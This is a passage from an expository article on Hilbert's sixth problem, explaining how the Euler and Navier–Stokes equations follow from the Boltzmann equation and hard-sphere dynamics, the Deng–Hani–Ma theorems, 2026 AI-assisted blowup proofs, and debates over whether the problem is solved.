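The right side of the Boltzmann equation is α times a collision term Q(f, f), which is gains minus losses. If α is large, any imbalance between the two changes f very quickly, so within a few mean free times f comes close to a Maxwellian, for which gains and losses balance. Only a Maxwellian balances them, because H stops falling only if collisions leave log f(v) + log f(w) unchanged. The only quantities that every collision preserves in this way are particle number, momentum and energy, so log f must be a combination of 1, v and |v|².

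But collisions happen at one place, and they do nothing to make the gas in one corner of a room agree with the gas in another. They produce a *local Maxwellian*,

M(t, x, v) = ρ / (2πΘ)^(d/2) × exp(−|v − u|² / 2Θ),

whose density ρ, mean velocity u and temperature Θ vary with place and time. (In the units used here each particle has mass 1, and Θ is the variance of each component of the velocity.) In three dimensions, five numbers at each place now describe what took a whole function of v before.

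Collisions conserve mass, momentum and energy, so they cannot change these five numbers directly. The numbers change only because particles travel from place to place, which is a much slower process than collisions.

### The Euler equations

To find out how they change, one multiplies the Boltzmann equation by 1, v or |v|²/2 and integrates over all velocities. The collision term drops out each time. For a flow along one axis, with v the velocity along it, the equations for mass and momentum are

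∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = 0,

∂(ρu)/∂t + ∂/∂x ∫ v² f dv = 0.

They hold exactly, however rare the collisions are. But they don't determine the motion, because the second one contains the average of v², the equation for that average contains the average of v³, and so on.

The local Maxwellian ends this chain. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so for f = M the integral is ρu² + ρΘ. The term ρΘ pushes on neighbouring gas as a pressure does, and p = ρΘ is in fact the ideal gas law. Energy works out just as simply, because M is symmetric around u and so no heat flows relative to the moving gas. In d dimensions the result is

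∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0,

∂(ρu)/∂t + ∇·(ρu⊗u) + ∇p = 0,

∂E/∂t + ∇·((E + p)u) = 0,

where E = ρ(dΘ + |u|²)/2 is the energy per unit volume and u⊗u is the table of products of the components of u. These are the compressible Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

### Hilbert's expansion

There is a gap in this argument. A local Maxwellian makes the right side of the Boltzmann equation zero, but the left side is usually not zero, so M does not solve the equation. In 1912 Hilbert looked for a solution in the form

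f = F₀ + δF₁ + δ²F₂ + …, with δ = 1/α.

He put this series into the equation and collected the terms with the same power of δ. The largest terms, of order 1/δ, give Q(F₀, F₀) = 0, so F₀ is a local Maxwellian. The terms of order 1 give

L F₁ = ∂F₀/∂t + v·∇F₀,

where L F is short for Q(F₀, F) + Q(F, F₀). This is a linear equation for F₁. Whatever F₁ may be, L F₁ contains no net mass, momentum or energy, since collisions create none. The equation can have a solution only if the right side contains none either, and when one writes this condition out, it is exactly the Euler equations for the ρ, u and Θ in F₀. Hilbert's own theory of integral equations showed that the condition is also sufficient. In this approach, then, nobody has to assume the laws of fluid motion. They are what it takes for the next correction to exist.

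F₁ is still not fully determined, because adding M times any linear combination of 1, v and |v|² leaves L F₁ unchanged. The condition for F₂ to exist determines this remaining part of F₁ through linear equations that resemble those for small disturbances of the Euler flow. Each later term is determined in the same way.

### Where viscosity comes from

Viscosity is hard to see in Hilbert's series because it appears only in the equations for the corrections. Sydney Chapman and David Enskog rearranged the calculation a few years later. In the *Chapman–Enskog expansion*, ρ, u and Θ are the true density, velocity and temperature of the gas and are not expanded in powers of δ. The expansion is f = M + δG₁ + …, where G₁ and the later terms contribute no mass, momentum or energy. The equation for G₁ resembles the one for F₁. Using the Euler equations to replace its time derivatives with space derivatives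 shows that G₁ is proportional to the gradients of u and Θ.

The velocity distribution is therefore slightly lopsided wherever the fluid's velocity or temperature varies. This adds a viscosity term, proportional to δ times the velocity gradient, to the flow of momentum. It also adds a heat conduction term, proportional to δ times the temperature gradient, to the flow of energy. With these terms, the Euler equations become the compressible Navier–Stokes equations.

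A rough estimate gives the same result. Suppose that the gas moves sideways at a speed u(y) that increases with height y. A particle that crosses height y from above had its last collision about one mean free path λ higher up, so it has slightly more sideways momentum than the gas it enters, while a particle from below has slightly less. About ρ√Θ particles cross a unit of area in a unit of time, so the exchange carries momentum downwards at a rate of about ρ√Θ × λ × du/dy. Since λ is about 1/(αρ), the viscosity is about √Θ/α. It does not depend on the density, because a thinner gas has fewer particles to carry momentum but each comes from further away. James Clerk Maxwell found this surprising when he derived it in 1860, and later confirmed it by experiment.

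One can calculate further terms of the Chapman–Enskog series, which contain higher derivatives. Gorban, citing Alexander Bobylev, writes that these terms are singular and that cutting the series off after them has no rigorous meaning.

### Keeping viscosity in the limit

Viscosity of order 1/α disappears as α tends to infinity, so the compressible Navier–Stokes equations describe a correction to the limit, not the limit itself. To keep viscosity in the limit, one considers a gas nearly at rest, with a flow velocity δu that is small compared with the speed of sound. The Reynolds number, which compares the flow's momentum with viscosity, is speed times length divided by viscosity. In a box of length 1 with viscosity of order δ, it is about δ|u|/δ = |u|, which does not depend on δ. The flow takes a time of order 1/δ to cross the box, so one follows the gas up to t = T/δ, where T is the time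 in the fluid equations.

Sound crosses the box many times in that period and evens out the pressure, and the gas flows as if nothing could compress it. The limit is the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier system,

∂u/∂t + u·∇u − μ₁Δu = −∇p, ∇·u = 0,

∂ρ/∂t + u·∇ρ − μ₂Δρ = 0,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are positive constants. Here ρ stands for the deviation of the density from its average, divided by δ. The temperature deviates by −ρ, so that warm gas is thinner and the pressure stays even.

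### Proofs for smooth and for rough solutions

Hilbert's series need not converge, so it proves nothing on its own. In 1980 Russel Caflisch made a finite piece of it rigorous. He began with a smooth solution of the compressible Euler equations, meaning one whose values and rates of change stay finite, and built the Boltzmann solution around it. In the version that Deng, Hani and Ma use, which includes later extensions by others, the solution is

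f = F₀ + δF₁ + … + δ⁶F₆ + h,

and the remainder h is at most of order δ^(3/2) for as long as the Euler solution stays smooth. Seven terms satisfy the Boltzmann equation up to an error of order δ⁶, so little drives h to grow. Its collisions with itself contribute about (1/δ) × (δ^(3/2))² = δ², which is also small. One of the extensions required the highest temperature in the gas to be less than twice the lowest, but Deng, Hani and Ma note that more refined methods remove this restriction.

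For slow flows, Isabelle Gallagher and Isabelle Tristani proved the corresponding result for the incompressible equations. Their result also starts from a smooth solution of the fluid equations, and it holds on any time interval where such a solution exists.

In 1991, Claude Bardos, François Golse and David Levermore proposed working instead with *weak solutions*, which satisfy the equations only on average over small regions and may be too rough to have derivatives. Jean Leray had shown in 1934 that the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations have weak solutions for all times, and DiPerna and Lions had proved something similar for the Boltzmann equation. Golse and Laure Saint-Raymond completed the plan in 2004 by showing that suitably scaled weak solutions of the Boltzmann equation lead to Leray's solutions. This approach has the advantage that it does not assume the fluid stays smooth. But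 it cannot be combined with the derivation from colliding balls, because Theorem 1 does not apply to weak solutions of the Boltzmann equation. Deng, Hani and Ma therefore rely on the results for smooth solutions.

### Theorems 2 and 3

Theorem 2 concerns slow flow in a periodic box of two or three dimensions. Take a smooth solution (u, ρ) of the Navier–Stokes–Fourier system up to time T, and set α = 1/δ. Draw the hard spheres at random, as in Theorem 1, with the initial density

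f₀ = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−|v|²/2) × [1 + δ( ½(2 + d − |v|²) ρ(0, x) + v·u(0, x) )],

plus a much smaller term that one may choose freely within limits. This is a gas at rest with a slight disturbance. Then at every time t up to T/δ, the true one-particle density differs from the same expression with ρ(δt, x) and u(δt, x) by a total of at most a constant times δ^(3/2). The disturbance itself has size δ, so the relative error is about √δ and tends to zero.

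The theorem also applies to single gases, not only to averages over many. For any smooth weight ψ(x), such as one concentrated in a small part of the box, the sum of ψ(xⱼ)vⱼ over the balls, divided by δN, is close to the integral of ψu with a probability that tends to 1. (For technical reasons, the sum leaves out extremely fast balls, which are very rare.) As with Lanford's theorem, this follows because pairs of balls are almost independent.

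Theorem 3 does the same for faster flow. It starts from a smooth solution of the compressible Euler equations up to a fixed time T, and draws the balls from the first seven terms of Hilbert's series plus a small free term. Up to time T, the one-particle density then differs from the local Maxwellian with that ρ, u and Θ by at most a constant times δ. (The formulas printed in the paper for recovering the velocity and temperature omit some factors of the density and the flow, but the correct ones follow by the same argument.)

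Both theorems assume that the gas starts close to the right local Maxwellian, and Theorem 3 also requires the right corrections up to order δ³. They prove that a gas that starts out behaving like a fluid continues to do so. The H-theorem makes it very plausible that a gas with some other distribution of velocities would settle into this state, but neither theorem proves it.

### The order of the limits

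The theorems are simplest to read as two successive limits. First, with the collision rate α fixed, the balls shrink and their number grows, and in the limit they follow the Boltzmann equation for that α. Then α tends to infinity.

The opposite order is impossible. For balls of fixed diameter ε in a box of volume 1, raising α means adding more balls. Their total volume is about αε/2, so the box is full before α reaches 2/ε.

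The two limits can also run together, provided that α grows slowly enough. A gas in Theorem 2 has to obey the Boltzmann equation until time αT, so the condition of Theorem 1 becomes

α × max(1, αT) ≪ (log |log ε|)^(1/2),

or α²T ≪ (log |log ε|)^(1/2) if αT is at least 1. The gas then becomes only barely denser than in the Boltzmann–Grad limit. Deng, Hani and Ma impose the same condition in Theorem 3. There the gas is followed only until time T, so Theorem 1 itself would require only the product of α and max(1, T) to be small in this sense.

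### Worked numbers

This condition is demanding even if ≪ is read generously as "less than". For α = 2 and T = 1, the left side is 4, so log |log ε| must exceed 16. Then |log ε| must exceed e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, and ε must be below about 10^(−3,860,000). A three-dimensional box would contain more than 10^(7,700,000) balls, whereas the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A gas with α = 2 also hardly behaves like a fluid, because a ball crosses a good part of the box between two collisions.

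For a molecule in an ordinary room, ε is about 10⁻¹⁰ of the room's length, which allows α²T to be at most about 1.8. But in air at normal pressure, the mean free path is about 70 billionths of a metre, so α is roughly ten million for a room three metres long. With T = 1, log |log ε| would have to exceed 10²⁸. The number of zeros after the decimal point in such an ε would itself have more than 10²⁷ digits.

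These figures reflect the method of proof, since air flows like a fluid without such tiny molecules. The double logarithm arises because the estimates for Theorem 1 add up over many layers of time, and Deng, Hani and Ma write that improving it seems hard with their methods.

A limit theorem asserts that for every tolerance there is a threshold beyond which the ideal gas stays within that tolerance. This answers a question of principle by showing that the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, including viscosity and the loss of energy to heat, follow from Newton's laws for bouncing balls and a random initial state, with no further physical assumption. But no real gas is past the threshold, so the theorem gives no information about any real gas. Experiments are still the reason to trust the Navier–Stokes equations in a wind tunnel, along with, perhaps, the formal expansions, whose corrections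 are tiny when the mean free path is tiny.

### Are these the right equations?

Some researchers doubt that kinetic theory really leads to the classical equations. Gorban and Karlin, in a 2014 review also titled *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, ask whether the density, velocity and temperature of a gas obey closed equations of their own, whether these have the form of Euler and Navier–Stokes, and whether a gas settles into such behaviour. They answer yes to all three questions if the flow is very slow compared with sound and the mean free path is very short, a regime they describe as "almost no flow at all". For the three-metre room, a flow speed of 1/α times the speed of sound is about 0.03 millimetres per second. Theorem 2 allows u to be any fixed size, but an ordinary draught would correspond to a u in the thousands. Outside this regime, their answers are "sometimes", "not always" and "possibly".

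They reached this view by studying models simple enough to solve exactly. In the simplest, p and u are small disturbances of pressure and velocity along one axis, and σ is the part of the stress that is not pressure:

∂p/∂t = −(5/3) ∂u/∂x,

∂u/∂t = −∂p/∂x − ∂σ/∂x,

∂σ/∂t = −(4/3) ∂u/∂x − σ/δ.

Collisions drive σ towards zero at the rate 1/δ. When δ is small, σ quickly settles near −(4/3)δ ∂u/∂x, which is the viscous stress in the Navier–Stokes equations. To go further, insert a wave proportional to exp(ikx + ωt), so that a larger k means a shorter wave. The three equations reduce to

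ω³ + ω²/δ + 3k²ω + 5k²/(3δ) = 0.

Two of the solutions are sound waves. Long waves decay at a rate of about (2/3)δk², as the Navier–Stokes equations also predict. The viscous term in those equations keeps growing like k², but in the model the decay rate of sound levels off and never exceeds 2/(9δ). This happens because stress in a gas takes about one mean free time to respond to the flow, and short waves are gone before it can. Gorban and Karlin call this saturation. They find it in every model they can solve and think it is universal.

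The exact equations for such models also contain an energy that depends on how sharply the density varies, much like the surface tension of a liquid. Marshall Slemrod built on this result to argue, in Gorban's summary, that the passage from the Boltzmann equation to the Euler equations fails in the most interesting cases, and that the equations Diederik Korteweg proposed for fluids with capillarity should replace the classical ones.

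This is consistent with Theorems 2 and 3. Theorem 2 applies in the regime where Gorban and Karlin accept the classical answer, and for smooth compressible flow, Caflisch's result shows that all corrections vanish as δ tends to zero. In the model above, the disagreement becomes serious only when the wavelength is comparable to the mean free path, and sound in a room has far longer wavelengths than that.

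Shock waves are a more serious case. A shock is only a few mean free paths thick, so the gradients inside it grow as fast as δ shrinks, and no expansion in powers of δ is reliable there. Gorban and Karlin point to an equation for shallow-water waves in which a vanishingly small extra term still changes the limit after the wave has steepened. This is an analogy, and their exact results concern simplified models, not the Boltzmann equation. But compressible flows often form shocks even from a smooth start, and Theorem 3 applies only until they do.

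### When the fluid solution breaks down

For the incompressible equations in three dimensions, nobody knew until 2026 whether smooth solutions could break down at all. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. (In two dimensions they never do, so there Theorem 2 covers any length of time.)

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof, found by an internal AI system, that smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down if an external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs, for every positive viscosity, a smooth force that makes the velocity of a fluid initially at rest become infinite after a finite time, while the total energy stays bounded. The result holds in unbounded space and in a periodic box. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported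 that the proof had passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and escapes along its axis. When a time s remains, its radius is about s^(1/2), its length s^(1/2−h) and its speed s^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The energy of the core is about its volume times the square of its speed,

s^(3/2−h) × s^(−1−2h) = s^(1/2−3h),

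which tends to zero even as the speed tends to infinity. The difficult part is that the force must remain smooth. The vortex does not fit smoothly onto the calmer fluid around it, and an external force that made up for the mismatch would become infinite. Small waves in a ring around the core transport the missing momentum instead. They grow by drawing energy from the shear there, until viscosity damps them.

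The same system had first proved a result for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* gives a smooth initial velocity, zero outside a bounded region, from which an incompressible fluid develops infinitely steep velocity gradients in a finite time with no external force. Each wave grows in the shear of the existing flow until it produces a stronger shear on a smaller scale, in which the next wave grows. Infinitely many of these stages occur in a finite time.

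Neither of these results applies directly to the gas of Deng, Hani and Ma. No force acts on their balls except during collisions, so Theorem 2 concerns an unforced fluid, whereas the September proof for Navier–Stokes requires a force. The Euler proof requires no force, but it concerns an incompressible fluid in unbounded space, and Theorem 3 is about compressible flow in a box.

For about ten weeks, the known breakdown did not affect Theorem 2, because the theorem has no external force. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had proved breakdown for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations in three dimensions. This result, too, has a formal proof in Lean. They computed an approximate solution that repeats itself on ever smaller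 scales and proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao does not say whether the result holds in a periodic box, which is the setting of Theorem 2. A singularity that forms in a tiny region probably doesn't depend much on conditions at the distant boundary, but that would need its own proof. The density in Theorem 2 makes no difference, because the flow carries it along and it does not affect u.

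The assumption of a smooth fluid solution is therefore a real restriction in three dimensions. Theorem 2 is still correct as stated, and it covers every period that ends before the breakdown.

The balls cannot break down in this way, because their total energy is fixed and no ball's energy can exceed that total. The vortex in OpenAI's proof suggests what would happen to a gas. In the scaling of Theorem 2, the gas moves at speed δu. When the remaining time s is close to δ², the gas reaches the speed of sound and the incompressible equations no longer apply. At nearly the same moment, the radius of the vortex shrinks to about one mean free path, and the gas stops behaving as a continuous fluid.

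OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that if a fluid developed a singularity, one would have to follow every particle individually. That conclusion is too strong for a thin gas, because the Boltzmann equation does not require the velocities to be near a Maxwellian and may well continue to hold. Theorem 1 would guarantee that it holds if the Boltzmann solution stayed bounded through the singularity, but nobody has shown this. Golse and Saint-Raymond's result continues past a singularity, but it starts from the Boltzmann equation rather than from the balls. Following a fluid from its particles through a singularity would require a version of Theorem 1 for the rough solutions they use.

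## Whether the 2025 result solves Hilbert's problem

Deng, Hani and Ma completed one derivation of the equations of fluids from Newton's laws, for a thin gas of hard spheres. Journalists, prize committees and other mathematicians have variously described the result as the solution of Hilbert's sixth problem, as a major case of it, and as one part of a question that is still essentially unsolved. Few of them doubt the proof, and they disagree mostly about what Hilbert's problem was.

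### The claim and how others reported it

In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Deng, Hani and Ma limit their claim to one part of the sixth problem, deriving the equations of fluids from Newton's laws through Boltzmann's kinetic theory. They concede in the introduction that the problem, read broadly, could include all of modern mathematical physics, but they narrow it to two questions from Hilbert's commentary. The first concerns the axioms of probability, which they consider settled, and the second is the passage from atoms to continua. They call the work on the second question "Hilbert's program" and say they have completed it. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, Deng described this passage as "a major part" of the sixth problem.

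Hilbert asked for the limiting processes that lead from atoms to the laws of continua. He did not require the Boltzmann equation as an intermediate step. Deng, Hani and Ma added it when they defined his program, and their claim is correct under that definition.

Live Science republished a Scientific American article by Jack Murtagh under the headline *Mathematicians just solved a 125-year-old problem, uniting 3 theories in physics*. But in the article, Murtagh wrote that the three mathematicians claimed to have reached one of Hilbert's subgoals, and that it is unclear whether anyone could ever know that the whole challenge was met. Quanta Magazine's *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math Opens Up the Secrets of Time* (2025) also varies in its wording, referring in one place to finally solving the sixth problem and in another to resolving "a major case" of it. The mathematician Dave Levermore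 told the magazine that the problem as Hilbert stated it is "never going to be solved".

In July 2026 Deng received a Fields Medal. The University of Chicago, where he works, reported the award in *UChicago Prof. Yu Deng receives Fields Medal, highest honor in mathematics* (Searcy, 2026). The article refers to Deng's "eventual resolution to Hilbert's sixth problem", but later limits this to "at least in this specific case". The official citation, in the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026), is narrower. It credits Deng for his work on waves and for deriving the Boltzmann equation "from hard-sphere dynamics for rarefied gases", but does not mention Hilbert or the equations of fluids.

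The most reserved verdict comes from another prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute's research award to Deng and Hani. In the citation, *Yu Deng*, the institute calls the derivation of macroscopic laws from microscopic models "essentially unsolved" and credits Deng, Hani and Ma with solving part of it. This judgement covers only the passage from atoms to continua, not the rest of physics.

Much of the variation comes from a change in the name's meaning. Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, a tribute to Deng, observes that mathematicians now often use "Hilbert's sixth problem" informally to mean only the one sentence about limiting processes. The online mathematics magazine Plus, for example, describes addressing the sixth problem as deriving Boltzmann's equation from Newton's laws and the fluid equations from Boltzmann's. Someone who uses the name this way can call the problem solved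 without meaning that anyone has axiomatized physics.

### Checking the proof

The mathematics was also in question for some months. Soon after the paper appeared, Sergio Simonella, a specialist in kinetic theory at Sapienza University in Rome, urged caution in an essay for the Italian website MaddMaths. He wrote that nobody outside the team had yet managed to reproduce the paper's iterative algorithm and that doing so would take a long time. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians were still studying the details in June 2025.

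By February 2026 Simonella had joined Bodineau, Gallagher and Saint-Raymond in writing the detailed exposition of the 2024 proof. All four had worked on the problem for years, so few people were better placed to find a serious error. They present the long-time theorem as established, although they still cite both papers as preprints. Later that year, Pulvirenti and Simonella called the 2025 work a landmark in *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems* (2026), because it contains the first derivation of the Euler equations from a particle system in three dimensions.

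### Thin gases and liquids

The most detailed published criticism accepts that the derivation is mathematically rigorous and attacks its physical meaning. Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, starts from the share of the box that the balls fill. In three dimensions, this share is

φ = (π/6) Nε³ = (π/6) αε.

In the limit it tends to zero, even when α grows at the slow rate the theorems allow. Gao concludes that the equations describe a "rescaled gas" and leave out typical properties of a liquid, such as the forces that hold it together and its ability to freeze or boil. He therefore considers the sixth problem still open.

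Some numbers show how much this matters. At ground level, a cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, which behave in collisions roughly like balls with a diameter of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. They fill

(π/6) × (3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰)³ × (2.5 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.0007

of the volume, or about 0.07 per cent. Neighbouring molecules are on average nine diameters apart, and each travels about 180 diameters between collisions. A cubic metre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁸ molecules. If one takes their diameter to be 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the usual distance between neighbours, they fill about 38 per cent of the volume, more than 500 times as much as in air. (Even the densest packing of equal balls fills only 74 per cent.) A water molecule is always in contact with its neighbours, so it makes little sense to describe its motion as free flight interrupted by collisions between pairs.

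Gao is therefore right that the theorems do not cover water. The mathematics is not in dispute, since Deng, Hani and Ma state that their scaling corresponds to dilute gases. But Gao goes too far in requiring a true fluid to be dense. Air around a wing obeys the equations of fluid flow, although more than 99.9 per cent of it is empty space. A gas behaves like a fluid when its mean free path is short compared with the size of the flow, as it is here.

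He also argues that as α grows, the balls collide so often that molecular chaos fails, and with it the Boltzmann equation on which the second step depends. This would invalidate the proof, but the argument concerns balls of fixed size whose number keeps growing until they no longer fit into the box. In the theorems, the balls either shrink first or shrink fast enough that φ tends to zero anyway. Deng, Hani and Ma also prove molecular chaos at later times, having assumed independence only at the start. The argument does explain why one cannot reach a liquid by applying the same method at higher densities. When balls fill a third of the space, each keeps hitting the same few neighbours, and the recollisions that the proof shows to be rare become normal.

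Defenders of the result can reply that Hilbert had gases in mind. He wanted mathematicians to make the method of mean values rigorous, especially in the kinetic theory of gases. In 1912 he worked on the Boltzmann equation himself, and Simonella quotes him as calling the theory of gases the most splendid application of the theorems on integral equations.

This reply is good but incomplete. Hilbert mentioned gases in his remarks on probability, but when he turned to mechanics, he asked for the laws of motion of continua and did not restrict them to gases. There he cited Boltzmann's book on the principles of mechanics, not Boltzmann's recent lectures on gas theory. Hilbert's next sentence is about rigid bodies. He probably saw gases as the natural first case, but his wording does not suggest that he would have stopped there.

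### Morrey's program

Simonella's essay divides the passage from atoms to continua into two mid-twentieth-century programs. Harold Grad's program is to derive the Boltzmann equation from Newton's laws for an extremely thin gas. Charles Morrey's, set out in 1955, is to go directly from particles to the equations of fluids at ordinary density, where the distance between molecules is comparable to the range of their forces. Simonella credits Deng, Hani and Ma with fulfilling Grad's program, at least under their assumptions, if the proof is correct. Morrey's program remains unsolved.

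The two programs let the number of particles grow at different rates. In three dimensions, Grad keeps Nε² fixed, while Morrey keeps Nε³ fixed, so that the particles always fill the same share of the volume. Morrey's limit amounts to looking at the same liquid from further and further away.

Pulvirenti and Simonella sketch how such a derivation should go. It starts with exact equations for mass, momentum and energy, which follow from Newton's laws without any approximation. Momentum can cross an imaginary surface in a fluid in two ways. Particles carry it across when they move, and particles on one side also push or pull on those on the other. In a thin gas the second effect is negligible, but in a liquid it is essential. The pressure is then

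p = ρΘ + (1/3V) × the average of the sum of r F(r) over all pairs of particles,

where V is the volume of a small region, r is the distance between two particles in it, and F(r) is the force with which they repel each other (negative if they attract). Physicists call this relation the *virial theorem*.

Calculating the average requires knowing how the particles are arranged. The usual assumption is *local equilibrium*, meaning that each small region contains a vast number of particles in the equilibrium state for that region's density, velocity and temperature. In this state, arrangements that require more energy are less probable. The pressure then depends only on density and temperature, and the exact equations become the Euler equations.

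These Euler equations differ slightly from those in Theorem 3, where p = ρΘ. For hard balls at low density, the pressure is approximately ρΘ(1 + 4φ). In air the extra term would add only about a quarter of one per cent, but if the balls were packed as closely as the molecules in water, the pressure would be about six times ρΘ. Attraction between molecules changes the result even more. An ideal gas with as many molecules per cubic metre as water would have a pressure of more than 1,300 atmospheres at room temperature, whereas the water in a glass is at a pressure of one atmosphere. Pulvirenti and Simonella therefore treat the two sets of Euler equations as separate, and think the route through the Boltzmann equation is accurate only in very special physical conditions.

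The difference is easier to miss in Theorem 2, because for slow flow at constant temperature engineers use the same incompressible Navier–Stokes equations for water as for air, with a different viscosity. But the theorem does not explain why these equations hold for water. In a thin gas, particles carry momentum from one layer to the next, so the viscosity rises with temperature. Water becomes less viscous when heated, because forces between neighbouring molecules transmit most of the momentum.

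Morrey's program lacks a proof that the particles reach local equilibrium and stay close to it. The H-theorem serves this purpose for the Boltzmann equation. For particles at ordinary density, one would have to prove that their motion erases all information about a small region except its mass, momentum and energy, and this is not true of every system that obeys Newton's laws. Identical rods that slide along a line, for instance, swap velocities when they collide, so their overall distribution of velocities stays the same instead of approaching a Maxwellian. In 1983 Carlo Boldrighini, Roland Dobrushin and Yuri Suhov derived a continuum limit for such rods, but it must track the density at every velocity.

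In 1993 Stefano Olla, S. R. S. Varadhan and Horng-Tzer Yau avoided the difficulty by changing the dynamics. Their particles exert forces on each other as in Newton's mechanics, but neighbouring particles also exchange momentum at random, in a way that preserves total momentum and energy. This noise destroys any other information the particles might retain. The three mathematicians compared the true probability distribution with the local equilibrium that the Euler equations predict, and proved that the two stay close for as long as the Euler solution is smooth. The noise is weak enough that it does not affect the limiting equations. The result strongly suggests that the Euler equations are correct for dense fluids, but it is not a derivation from Newton's laws, because the proof needs the noise at every stage before the limit. Bodineau and colleagues report that full results of this kind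 exist only for random dynamics, and describe the direct limit from deterministic particles as "far from being understood".

Besides the rods, Pulvirenti and Simonella name only one exception, a particle that bounces among fixed round obstacles arranged in a regular pattern. Its motion is chaotic enough for mathematicians to prove that it spreads by diffusion. This model is very different from a fluid because its moving particles do not collide with each other.

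The debate is about whether Hilbert's problem includes Morrey's program, which both sides accept is still open. Simonella points out that in 1900 no one could have distinguished Morrey's program from Grad's or stated either properly. Hilbert therefore cannot have insisted on Morrey's, which supports those who call the problem solved, but he also cannot have meant to ask only for Grad's. A reader who goes by the words "laws of motion of continua" would expect an answer to include water, the most familiar continuum.

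### Hard spheres and real molecules

Another objection is that nature contains no hard spheres. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *How a Fried-Chicken Question Helped a Mathematician Cut Through Time* notes that the model's balls do not rotate, vibrate, react chemically or give off radiation, all of which real molecules may do.

Ignoring rotation alone causes a noticeable error. Nitrogen and oxygen molecules store part of their energy by spinning, while the balls in Theorem 3 store it only by moving from place to place, so a gas of balls resists sudden compression more strongly. With the measured pressure and density of air at 20 °C, the Euler equations of Theorem 3 give a speed of sound of about 374 metres per second, while the true value is about 343. This 9 per cent error is much larger than the one from neglecting the volume of the molecules. The model is more accurate for gases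 such as helium and argon, which consist of single atoms.

Real molecules also obey quantum mechanics, which Pulvirenti and Simonella explicitly set aside. In quantum mechanics a particle has no exact position and velocity at the same time, so the starting point of the 2025 derivation is, strictly speaking, false. It is still a good approximation for air between collisions. The quantum wavelength of a nitrogen molecule at room temperature is about 0.02 nanometres, around a twentieth of its diameter. Quantum mechanics is needed mainly to calculate what happens in a collision.

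Physicists have had a quantum version of the Boltzmann equation since the late 1920s. Let f now be the average number of particles in each quantum state. The difference between gain and loss, f(v′)f(w′) − f(v)f(w), then becomes

f(v′)f(w′)(1 ± f(v))(1 ± f(w)) − f(v)f(w)(1 ± f(v′))(1 ± f(w′)).

The plus signs apply to *bosons*, such as helium-4 atoms, which are more likely to enter a state that others already occupy. The minus signs apply to *fermions*, such as electrons, which cannot share a state. Multiplying this out cancels the terms with four factors of f and leaves Boltzmann's classical term, plus or minus the collision term from the equation for waves that Deng and Hani had derived earlier. In air, f is less than one in a million, so the classical term dominates. When many bosons occupy each state, the wave term dominates. Deng and his collaborators have proved long-time theorems that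 correspond to both extremes, but the two proofs together do not derive the quantum equation, because neither starts from a quantum system of many interacting particles.

Others have worked on that problem directly. In 2000 László Erdős and Horng-Tzer Yau derived a Boltzmann equation for a single quantum particle in a weak random force field. Their equation is linear because the particle interacts only with the field, not with other particles like itself. With Manfred Salmhofer, they later showed that such a particle spreads by diffusion over longer times. In 2004 Dario Benedetto, François Castella, Raffaele Esposito and Mario Pulvirenti studied many quantum particles that interact weakly with each other. They expanded the solution in a series, much as Lanford had for hard spheres, and proved that for short times part of the series converges to the solution of a Boltzmann equation with the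 collision probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts. They could not prove that the rest of the series vanishes in the limit.

The quantum objection is a weak reason to deny that the result solves Hilbert's problem, which he posed in 1900, before quantum mechanics existed. Hilbert also wanted mathematicians to study all logically possible theories, including those that do not describe the world. Deng, Hani and Ma accordingly treat Newton's laws as axioms and prove what follows from them. The objection is stronger against the popular claim that they have placed the physics of real fluids on firm foundations, because that would still require connecting the classical model with the quantum theory of molecules.

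### The status of the problem

Lists of Hilbert's problems now often divide the sixth into two parts. They mark the first, the axioms of probability, as settled in 1933. For the second, the passage from atoms to continua, they may give 2025 with a question mark or note that the answer depends on how one interprets the problem.

Whether the 2025 result solves Hilbert's problem depends on what he was asking for. If he wanted the equations of fluids derived from hard spheres through the Boltzmann equation, Deng, Hani and Ma have done it for smooth flows in a periodic box. The box has no walls, so their theorems do not cover air flowing past a wing, and Pulvirenti and Simonella note that the Euler equations are often inadequate near solid boundaries anyway. Hilbert's words are closer to a broader task, explaining the motion of continua in general. The result covers one important case of that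 task, so the Clay Mathematics Institute's phrase "part of the problem" fits it best. Pulvirenti and Simonella find it hard to determine which limit Hilbert had in mind, and prefer to see the sixth problem as anticipating a whole area of research.

Dividing the problem in two also leaves out most of what Hilbert asked for in his opening sentence, an axiomatic treatment of the physical sciences. The axioms of probability and a theorem about gases do not provide axioms for electricity, heat or gravitation, and even a complete solution of Morrey's program would not provide them.

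## Axioms for mechanics, heat, relativity and quantum mechanics

Mathematicians and physicists have written axioms for most of the major theories of physics, one theory at a time. In mechanics, heat, relativity and quantum mechanics, these axioms made it possible to prove some statements that physicists had previously assumed. In quantum mechanics, one of these theorems also led to a long dispute about what it had ruled out.

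### Mechanics

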